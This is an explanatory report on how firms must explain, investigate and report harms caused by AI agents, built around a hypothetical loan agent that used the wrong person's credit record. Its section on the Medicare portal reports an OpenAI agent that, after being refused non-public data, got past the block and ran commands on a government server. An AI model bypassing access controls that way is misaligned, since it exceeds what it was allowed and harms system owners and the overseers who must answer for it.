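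The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the new rule removes liability for neutral practices that disproportionately affect a protected group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts lending programs for disadvantaged groups. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the section on adverse action notices is unchanged. A pending lawsuit seeks to overturn the amendments, but the duty to give reasons doesn't depend on its outcome.

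The amendments may still make the notice more important in cases like this one. The CFPB observed in 2021 that surnames are less varied in some ethnic groups, so members of those groups are more likely to share a name. An agent that matches records by name would tend to make more mistakes with their applications. Under the amended Regulation B, that pattern isn't discrimination unless the lender intended it, although Cooley notes that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still impose liability. An applicant who can't use the pattern to show discrimination needs a notice that reveals the mistake in her own case even more.

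The CFPB publishes a sample notice that lists common reasons, including "Excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender would naturally choose that reason for a debt ratio of 600%. The applicant would learn which factor the software used but not that both figures were wrong, and she may well think she has borrowed too much.

The lender can reasonably argue that the notice is sufficient. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored, but not to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The software rejected her application because of the ratio, and the lender gave her that reason.

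The applicant can reply that "obligations" means her obligations, and the lender considered someone else's. Her argument seems the better one once the lender knows about the mix-up, because it would then be defending a reason it knows to be false about her.

Until the lender discovers the error, it might rely on an exception for an "inadvertent error" in a notice. It would have to prove that the error was mechanical, electronic or clerical and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. It is unclear whether a model's poor choice of record counts as an electronic error. A lender whose validation stage ran before the figures arrived would also struggle to show that its procedures were reasonably designed. Even if the exception applied, it would excuse only the notice, not the refusal.

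The CFPB has addressed complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said a lender can't use its algorithm's complexity as an excuse for not identifying its reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest item on the sample form if that item doesn't accurately reflect their reason. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should be careful about relying on older guidance. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation, not the circulars.

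The Fair Credit Reporting Act seems better suited to a mistake about a credit record, but it could leave this applicant with no way to get the mistake corrected. Because the lender relied on a credit report, it must tell her which agency supplied it and that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute any errors. The report she orders correctly shows debts of 1,200 a month, and the agency's record of her namesake is accurate too. The error arose only when the agent used the namesake's record for her application, so the agency would find nothing wrong if it investigated. The lender must also tell her that the agency didn't make the decision and can't explain it, so she would have to go back to the lender for an explanation.

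The two laws also differ in what she can do about a breach. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, she can sue for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Most courts have held that individuals can't sue over the notice required by section 615 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which leaves enforcement to regulators.

Some states have rules that fit the affected customer's problem more closely. Minnesota's consumer privacy act, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. If the data were inaccurate, they can have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated. California's regulations on automated decision-making require firms to explain, on request, the logic and outcome of significant decisions, including lending decisions. Firms already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to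 comply.

However, both states exempt personal data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what lenders hold about consumers. The rules that suit the applicant best may therefore not help her. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that included a right to a statement of reasons, to correct data and to appeal. The legislature has since postponed and reconsidered it, so a lender there needs to check the current text.

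### The UK rules

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Firms can now make significant automated decisions more freely than in the EU, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

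A decision falls under these rules if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. An employee who clicks "refuse" whenever the software shows a ratio above 43% is probably not meaningfully involved, but one who opens the file and compares the dates of birth probably is. That comparison might also have revealed the mistake.

The Act doesn't specify whether "information about the decision" includes the reasons. The right to meaningful information about the logic remains in Article 15 of the UK GDPR. UK courts can consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when they interpret that right, but the judgment doesn't bind them.

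The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been revising its guidance to reflect the Act. Its guide *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute before the Act, remains useful because it separates several kinds of explanation. A "rationale explanation" gives the reasons for a decision, and a "data explanation" describes the data behind it. If the lender gave this applicant only the rationale, she would learn that her debts were too high for her income, but she would need the data explanation to find out that the debts weren't hers.

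### Is the choice of record a decision, part of the logic or a data error?

The refusal is clearly a decision. It is less clear how EU law would classify the agent's earlier choice of the namesake's record, and the applicant's rights depend on that classification. Neither of the CJEU's judgments concerned an agent, so they can only be applied by analogy.

The *SCHUFA* judgment supports treating the agent's choice of record as a decision in its own right, because the court focused on an earlier output that largely determined the final refusal. In the lender's case, the software relied entirely on the agent's figures. If choosing the record was a decision, the applicant could demand human intervention in that choice and an explanation of it.

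But the score in *SCHUFA* assessed how likely a person was to pay, whereas the agent only selected a file. The court also worried about a gap in protection. The agency that understood the score claimed it had made no decision, and the bank that made the decision didn't know how the score worked. Here one lender controls every stage of the loan process, so that gap doesn't arise. A single run could also contain dozens of decisions if every influential step counted as one. The argument would be stronger if an outside company ran the agent and sold completed applications to lenders.

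The CJEU defined the "logic involved" broadly, as "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles by which a firm uses personal data to reach a result. Matching people by name without checking the date of birth is a procedure, so it is part of the logic, and it explains this result better than the debt ratio does. The court also said that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the firm used, so an honest answer here has to include the fact that some of the data weren't hers. Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed a different score from the one it actually used, and the court classed an explanation of that difference as information about the logic.

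If tests show that the agent would open the wrong record in 38% of runs, as in the earlier example, the error is frequent enough to be a feature of how the system works. That weakens any objection by the lender that opening the wrong file was a slip rather than a procedure it applies generally. The court didn't want customers to receive a description of every step, which limits the detail she can expect but hardly justifies leaving out the step that went wrong.

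On the view that the mistake is a data error, the lender's file on the applicant contains a false statement about her debts, and Article 16 gives her the right to have it corrected. Neither she nor the lender needs to establish why the agent made the mistake before the lender corrects the file. The CJEU lends this view some support too, because it assigned questions about the accuracy of the data to the right of access.

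Correcting the data doesn't by itself reverse the refusal. If she disputes only the debts, the lender's software will still refuse her, at 360%, because of the income field. The lender might also close the matter as an isolated error without fixing the search. The agent's choice of stage can't be a data error, because entering a figure late doesn't make it inaccurate. The lender can therefore tell her that the figures bypassed validation only by explaining the procedure.

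The most defensible position combines two of these views. It treats the refusal as the decision, and the rule for matching records, the unlabelled income field and the missed validation as part of the logic behind it. It treats the wrong debts and the misread income as data for the lender to correct. This gives the applicant an explanation, a correction and a way to contest the refusal, without treating each tool call as a separate legal event.

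### A legal reason and an actual cause

None of these laws clearly entitles the applicant to know why the model chose the record. The US rules require the lender to disclose the factors it considered, and the EU rules require it to explain the procedure it applied. Both require a truthful account, so a plausible but unfaithful one would breach them. But the lender can truthfully state what it used and how without knowing whether the order of the search results led the agent to the wrong woman.

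This gap matters less to the applicant than one might expect, because to contest the refusal she needs the figures the lender used more than she needs to know why the agent made its choice. US law is weak here because it lets the lender name the factor but withhold the figures.

The customer would need to know what caused the mistake if she suspected discrimination, for example that the agent takes less care with foreign-sounding names. The lender could give her the right figures and approve her loan without addressing that suspicion. The mistake would look the same whether or not she was right, so someone would have to rerun the agent with different names to find out. None of the laws described here clearly obliges the lender to do that at her request. Whether it must do so for its supervisor is a separate question.

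A firm can also be liable even if it can't explain its system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812 in all, without needing to know why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind courts, but its reasoning is conventional.

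If anything, a firm that can't explain its system is in a worse position. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation, and a firm responsible for the processing escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A US lender that relies on the exception for inadvertent errors must also prove that it applies. A lender with no record of what its agent read and wrote would find it very hard to prove either.

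## What a firm must show its regulator

The lender can settle the applicant's complaint by correcting two figures and approving her loan. Its regulator will want to know whether the same error affected other people and whether it could happen again. The lender needs much more evidence to answer those questions than to explain one decision to a customer.

### What a supervisor asks after a harmful action

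No single law lists the questions, but they tend to cover six matters.

| Question | What the applicant needs | What the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The figures used and whose they were | A timed sequence from search to refusal, checked against the credit agency's own records |
| What caused it? | That the lender matched records by name | Tests of the record, the income field and the timing |
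| How many customers did it affect? | Usually nothing | A count of wrong refusals and wrong approvals |
| Which control failed? | Usually nothing | Why validation ran too early and why nobody noticed |
| Who was responsible? | Someone who can correct the decision | The managers in charge of the agent, the pipeline and the supplier |
| What has changed? | A new decision on her loan | The repair, evidence that it works, and a plan for earlier customers |

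The number of customers affected can be hard to establish. Suppose the agent has handled 20,000 applications, and in 600 of them the credit search returned more than one person with the applicant's name. The lender checks a random 200 of the 600 by hand and finds that the agent opened the wrong record in 70, or 35%. That suggests about 210 wrong records among the 600, with a 95% interval from 178 to 242. The lender could give its supervisor this estimate within days. But the sample doesn't identify the people affected in the other 400 cases, so the lender still has to check each of those cases before it can remedy all the errors.

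Suppose the full check finds 210 decisions based on the wrong person's credit record. With the correct figures, 60 refusals become approvals, 25 approvals become refusals and 125 decisions stay the same. A lender that relied on complaints would learn of some of the 60 mistaken refusals and probably none of the 25 mistaken approvals. The supervisor has reason to care about all 210, because in each case the agent read the credit record of someone who hadn't applied.

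More than one control failed. The validation stage ran too early and checked only income, and the lender had no alarm for implausible results. An alarm for debt ratios above 200% would have stopped this refusal, which was based on a ratio of 600%. But with the namesake's debts alone, the ratio would have been 50%, and the alarm would not have gone off.

The lender must also show that its repair works. If the agent opens the right record in all 200 test runs after the repair, its error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean about 9 wrong records in the next 600 such cases. A supervisor might therefore prefer an ordinary program that blocks any record with a different date of birth, because that check doesn't depend on the model's choice.

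A supervisor is also better placed than an applicant to find out whether the agent takes less care with foreign-sounding names, because supervisors can usually demand information from the firms they oversee. In the US, however, section 1002.15 of Regulation B prevents agencies from obtaining the results of some voluntary tests for discrimination if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. This privilege is meant to encourage lenders to run such tests.

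### Why the rules on model risk fit complex models badly

Banks have long had to manage model risk, the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), helps supervisors around the world improve their practice. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the institute, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examined how well existing guidance suits AI. They reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. The views are their own, not those of the BIS.

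Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability, but many of their other provisions depend on it. Senior managers should understand a model well enough to challenge it. Developers should document its theory, assumptions and logic, and independent validators should judge whether it is conceptually sound. A bank can do all this for a simple formula that predicts defaults from income and debt, but not for a language model, whose output depends on billions of parameters and partly on chance.

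Under the guidelines, banks should also rate their models by risk and examine the riskiest most closely. Greater complexity raises a model's rating, so explainability matters most for models that are hard to explain, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe.

Renting a model makes this harder. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because others had supplied it. Japan's guidelines accept that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model with the best information available, but in the United Arab Emirates, a bank must treat a supplier's model that it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. A strict reading of that rule would seem to exclude almost any agent built on a rented language model.

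Two further gaps affect the loan agent. Some guidelines require a set process for changing a model, but it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model. A new field description can alter an agent's choices even if the model stays the same. Most of the guidelines also focus on models for regulatory capital, the funds a bank must hold against losses, and don't expressly cover what a bank owes the customers affected by a model.

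Explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME don't close these gaps. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these methods' explanations can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They give a similar warning about the reasoning text of language models.

### The proposal to accept limited explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could sometimes allow a model that falls short of their standards for explanation, provided that it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models and that the shortfall is limited. Supervisors would also weigh the risk of the particular use.

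In return, the bank would accept safeguards, which could include frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, some of them run by outsiders, continuous monitoring, stricter control of data and human oversight. Automatic "circuit breakers" would stop the model in extreme situations. The bank would have to be ready to quickly withdraw any model that could seriously harm customers or the bank itself. For capital calculations, supervisors could limit complex models to certain kinds of risk or set a minimum for the result.

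The argument for this trade is that a ban could deprive customers and banks of better decisions. A model that predicts defaults more accurately could spare people loans they can't repay, even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

A 2023 report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite as an alternative view, found that complex models may not always predict better than models people can interpret. If a simpler model does as well, the bank has no reason to ask for an exception. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly answer this objection by suggesting that developers compare a complex model with simpler ones to justify using it.

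It is also hard to see how a supervisor would confirm that a model's shortfall is limited when there is no accepted measure of a correct explanation. The decision would probably rest on judgment. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that supervisors will need to train their staff to assess what firms submit.

The safeguards might not catch the loan agent's errors either. A consistency test would pass an agent that opened the namesake's record every time. A circuit breaker wouldn't trip at debts of 2,000 a month, because that is an ordinary figure. To catch these errors, a safeguard has to check the action itself, for example by comparing dates of birth before the agent can use a record.

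The proposal seems more workable if the lender has to justify each task separately. A language model may well read varied payslips better than a fixed program can. But a simple rule that anyone can explain is enough to match a name and a date of birth, and the lender would struggle to show that an agent does it better. The lender could ask for an exception for reading documents and use ordinary software to choose the record.

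### How supervisors differ

In April 2026, the US banking agencies replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the supervisor of national banks, states that generative and agentic AI "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are novel and changing quickly. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and the OCC won't criticize a bank for not complying with it.

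The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules from its definition of a model. The calculation that refused the loan at the lender's decision stage would therefore probably not count as a model, and neither would the agent that supplied the wrong figures.

The OCC withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk at the same time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited that handbook as an example of guidance on whether a model is explainable enough for its use, so their account of the US is now out of date.

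An opinion article in American Banker criticizes the agencies for leaving banks to work out agentic AI for themselves. Another article there argues that agents still need governance, and that the agencies may have excluded them only because the technology is moving too fast for a fixed framework. The OCC's explanation supports the second view, and the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. Meanwhile, the binding rules still apply. Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application and the recorded information used to evaluate it for 25 months, or longer if the lender knows it is under investigation.

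Hong Kong has begun to address agents directly. In October 2026, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) replaced its 2019 AI principles with guidance containing nine principles, grouped under accountability, resilience and trust. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the guidance sets more detailed expectations for the role of a bank's board, risk management and transparency. The HKMA also plans a discussion paper on supervising agents, which will consider a register of important agents, ways to intervene in what they do, and "intent-anchored accountability". The phrase could mean comparing an agent's actions with what the bank authorized it to do. If so, it would suit the loan case, because the lender would not need to explain the model before showing that the agent had departed from its task.

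OSFI published the final version of Canada's Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions and covers AI models as well as older kinds. The earlier draft, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, expected validators to ensure that the relevant people could understand a model. From May 2027, a bank that uses the same agent in Toronto and New York may therefore have to validate it under Canadian guidance but not under US guidance.

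In Singapore, the Monetary Authority's principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency give customers ways to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. In November 2025, the authority proposed broader guidelines on managing AI risk, which would cover AI agents.

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, said in 2024 that people cannot critically assess results they cannot understand, explain or reproduce. It has looked more closely at explainability where firms had to justify decisions to clients, auditors or FINMA itself. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, FINMA wanted to know what drives an application and how it behaves under different conditions. A re-run test could provide that kind of evidence for an agent.

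In its 2023 principles on model risk, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority treats a lack of explainability as adding to a model's complexity, and it expects banks to control more complex models more closely. It also expects a bank to name a senior manager responsible for model risk, so the supervisor knows whom to ask.

| Place | Document | Status | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Model-risk guidance, 2026 | Guidance, not enforceable | Excluded |
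| Hong Kong | Nine principles, 2026 | Supervisory guidance | Separate discussion paper planned |
| Canada | Guideline E-23 | Supervisory guidance from 1 May 2027 | Probably covered as AI models |
| Singapore | Principles on fairness and transparency, 2018 | Guidance | Covered by the guidelines proposed in 2025 |
| Switzerland | AI guidance, 2024 | Guidance | Covered by general expectations for AI |
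| UK | Model-risk principles, 2023 | Supervisory expectations for certain banks | No separate standard |

None of these documents is a statute, but a firm must still answer its supervisor's questions. Swiss law, for example, requires supervised firms to give FINMA the information it needs and to report important incidents immediately. UK firms must deal openly with their regulators and tell them anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. If the loan agent had opened 210 wrong credit records, a UK lender would be unwise to wait for the regulator to ask about it.

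### Logs and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of AI systems to keep logs and report incidents. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A lender that builds an agent for its own use on a rented model is probably both.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Start date for a credit system |
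|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, monitor the system and report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

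These duties cover only high-risk systems. As with Article 86, the customer's right to an explanation, the loan agent may not count as high-risk, and an agent already in service when the duties start may be exempt. The Omnibus postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 but not Article 73, but a provider probably has nothing to report under Article 73 until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they take effect on 2 August 2028.

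Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't specifically mention the search results an agent saw or the values its software converted, so a lender could keep a log that arguably complies and still be unable to explain the refusal. Six months may also be too short, because banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, sometimes for longer.

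A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, which is the category most relevant to lending. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a single wrong record might count on a literal reading, though legislators probably didn't want a report of every clerical error. A pattern of wrong records among people with surnames common in one ethnic group would be a much clearer case.

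The provider must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days after a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later, so it can't wait until it has finished testing the cause.

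Article 73 also forbids the provider to change the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. If an engineer finds the loan agent's fault, the lender should notify the authorities before correcting the field name or replacing the search tool, and keep copies of the old instructions, schemas and model version. It could switch the agent off in the meantime.

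The GDPR already sets a shorter deadline. A firm must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It is debatable whether the agent's use of the namesake's record is a breach of security or just a processing error.

### Insurance and medicine

Insurance supervisors take a somewhat different approach from the exception Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest for banks. According to their summary of a July 2025 paper, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers consider a simpler model when the risks are high or the tools for explaining a complex model are limited. If an insurer can't explain a highly complex system as fully as it wants to, it should consider and document other measures, such as better data controls and human oversight. The summary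 doesn't include superior performance as a condition.

The association also wants systems to fail safely or pass the case to a person in unfamiliar conditions where they can't be relied on. An AI claims agent that found two policyholders with the same name, for example, would stop and ask an employee. The lender could adopt this rule too, since a program can detect matching names even if no one knows how the model chooses between them.

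US rules on medical devices (21 CFR Part 803) generally give a manufacturer 30 days to report information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, whether through a fault in the device or a user's mistake. The manufacturer reports first and investigates the cause afterwards. These rules wouldn't cover every AI agent in a hospital, because software for purely administrative work isn't a medical device.

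### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by the Australian government. OpenAI had asked the agent, which had fewer safeguards than the company's public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

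| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, rate the impact "low" and take the portal offline |
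| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

In its email, OpenAI described fairly precisely what had happened. The model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed personal information or kept its access, and it offered supporting evidence. Services Australia then reviewed its own logs to check that the agent had done nothing beyond what the email described.

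Some early public statements were less reliable. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the agent's dealings with three other websites, including the Institute's, as "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute, which few people would call normal.

The cause of the agent's choice is much less clear. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions the company didn't intend. These statements describe the agent's task and the obstacle it met, but not why it got around the obstacle instead of stopping. An investigator with the complete trajectory could test possible reasons by re-running the agent from the point where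 it was refused, for example with a clearer message that the data were private.

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. To find out how many others were affected, the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data with some 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

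Controls failed at both OpenAI and the government. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese wanted to know why government systems hadn't detected the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email.

Members of parliament also pressed Kwon on the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he added that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was a mistake and said it is better to inform people even with partial information. OpenAI sent the email 29 days after its security team recorded the incident.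 If the AI Act's 15-day limit had applied from that date, a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the Act doesn't govern an incident in Australia, and the breach might not have met its definition of a serious incident.

The government was slow too. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A firm that has to report an incident should therefore find out in advance who will read the report.

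A firm must show what it has changed. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if they misuse the internet. He said this system had enabled the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, though that figure is the company's own account of one case. OpenAI is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Such measures can limit the harm even if nobody knows why the agent bypassed the block.

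On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. It hasn't released the full report, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The public therefore doesn't know what the review found about the agent's behaviour or the government's failure to detect it.

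It is also unsettled whether anyone broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

OpenAI had no clear duty to report the breach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a legal requirement, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Albanese said the recommendations include mandatory reporting, but the wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce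 a bill in 2027, along with a regulator that could impose significant penalties.

The review also suggested a new offence for a company whose AI model engages in harmful conduct that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. A court could then convict the company based on what precautions it took, without establishing why the model acted as it did.

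## How to write an explanation that the evidence supports

After an agent harms someone, the firm usually knows far more about what the agent did than why. A good explanation separates the two so that readers can tell which parts the firm has established.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

The table ranks four claims the lender could make about the refused loan, starting with the one that needs the least evidence.

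| Claim | Evidence it needs | Overclaim | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | A complete log, checked against other systems | "The agent checked the applicant's credit record." | "The agent opened the credit record of another person with the applicant's name." |
| What the model said | The reasoning text in the log | "The agent opened that record because the name matched." | "Before it opened the record, the agent wrote, 'The name matches the application.' Both records had that name." |
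| What would have changed the outcome | A recalculation or a re-run test | "With the right income, we would have approved the loan." | "With the right income and the right debts, we would have approved the loan. Correcting only one of them would not have been enough." |
| Why the model chose as it did | Many re-runs with one factor changed, which seldom give a full answer | "The agent opened the wrong record because it came first." | "The agent opens the wrong record more often when it comes first. We can't be certain that this decided her case." |

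Even a statement based on an accurate log can claim too much. For example, someone who sees a credit lookup in the log may write that the agent "checked the applicant's credit record." That phrase describes the task the lender set, and the lookup alone doesn't show that the agent completed it.

Verbs such as "assumed", "ignored" and "decided" are risky because they describe a mental process that nobody has tested. "Opened", "wrote" and "sent" describe events in the log. An explanation that uses only verbs like these may sound flat, but the lender can defend all of it.

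A claim about what would have changed the outcome can be true but misleading, like the earlier claim about an income of 55,800. The firm chooses which change to mention, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that firms may use this power to serve interests other than the customer's.

Two other common sentences need evidence. "This was an isolated error" requires a search for similar cases, and "We have fixed the problem" requires a test of the repair. A lender that has done neither should say that it is still checking.

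### Two explanations of the refusal

Suppose the lender has finished its main checks and approved the loan. It could write to the applicant as follows:

> On 3 March we refused your loan application. That decision was wrong, and we have now approved the loan. An AI system prepared your application and took debts of 2,000 a month from someone else's credit record, while your own record shows 1,200 a month. We also treated your pay of 4,000 a month as your pay for a whole year, and a check that should have caught this error ran too early. With the right figures, your debts take up 30% of your income, which is below our limit of 43%. We have corrected your file. If any figure in this letter is wrong, or if you disagree with the new decision, you can call Ana Ruiz on the number above. She can look at your documents and change the decision. You can also complain to the authority named below.

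The letter leaves out the agent's sentence about the matching name, because it would explain nothing to the customer and might sound like an excuse. The letter also gives no reason why the agent opened the wrong record.

The supervisor needs a longer account. The test results here are invented, like the rest of the case:

> Our agent searched the credit agency by name and received two records, each with a date of birth. It opened the first, which belongs to another person. A timer started validation at 10:02, before the agent entered its figures at 10:05. The agent entered debts of 2,000 a month, and an income of 4,000 in a field that our software reads as annual. The software calculated a debt ratio of 600% and refused the loan. The correct ratio is 30%, and either wrong figure alone would have led to a refusal. The credit agency's record of searches agrees with our log. Validation checks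 only income, so it could not have caught the wrong debts, and we had no alarm for implausible ratios. We ran the agent 200 times from the point just before it opened the record, and it opened the wrong one in 76 runs. When we reversed the order of the records, it did so in 22 of 200, a difference of 27 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 35). When we renamed the income field "annual_income", the agent entered 4,000 in 6 of 200 runs, compared with 188 before. Of 20,000 applications, 600 produced more than one person with the applicant's name. We checked all 600 and found that the agent had used the wrong record in 210. With the right figures, 60 refusals become approvals, 25 approvals become refusals and 125 decisions stay the same. A program now blocks any record with a different date of birth, the income field states its period, and validation waits for the figures. The head of lending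 operations is responsible for these changes. The order of the records probably made the difference in this case, but we cannot establish this, and we do not know why the order affects the model. We have not yet tested whether the agent makes more mistakes with names common in particular ethnic groups, and we are still counting the applications in which a wrong income passed validation.

The word "probably" is justified because, by the calculation used earlier for the order of tools, reversing the records would have prevented the mistake in at least 54 of the 76 runs (71%), before allowing for sampling error.

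### Whether a justification is enough

The letter to the applicant justifies the new decision without explaining the model's choice. Some writers think that this is all a firm owes. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) sets out the distinction they rely on. An explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification also gives the reasons why the decision is right and just. The argument can be put as follows:

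1. A customer is entitled to a correct decision under a defensible rule.
2. Whether a decision is correct depends on the facts and the rule, whatever process produced it.
3. A firm can seldom establish why a model made a particular choice.
4. So the firm owes her a justification of the outcome, and it does not owe her a causal account of the model.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) supports a version of this view with a credit-scoring example. It cites European data protection guidelines under which a firm should state which categories of data it used, why they are relevant and how it used the resulting profile in the decision. A firm can do this without describing the model's inner workings.

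The law doesn't always require human decision-makers to give reasons either. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) notes that a judge can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation, but must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge an error. If reasons are meant to expose errors, then explaining the figures and the rule works well in the loan case. The lender would have found that it couldn't justify the original refusal when it put the applicant's real debts and income into the formula.

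The argument is harder to defend for the 125 decisions that stayed the same after the lender corrected the figures. Each outcome was justified, but the agent had used the wrong person's record. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) calls such decisions "accidentally justified" and argues that people need protection from them too, because a decision-maker who is right by luck may be wrong next time. Alexander Wong of the University of Waterloo made a similar point at the forum OSFI described, saying that explainability helps to ensure "that the right decision is being made for the right reason".

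To prevent a repeated error, a firm has to trace it to a step in its process, but often doesn't have to explain the model's choice at that step. The lender had to find out that the debts came from a name search before it could block records with the wrong date of birth. It didn't need to know why the model favoured the first record, because the new program rejects records with the wrong date of birth wherever they appear.

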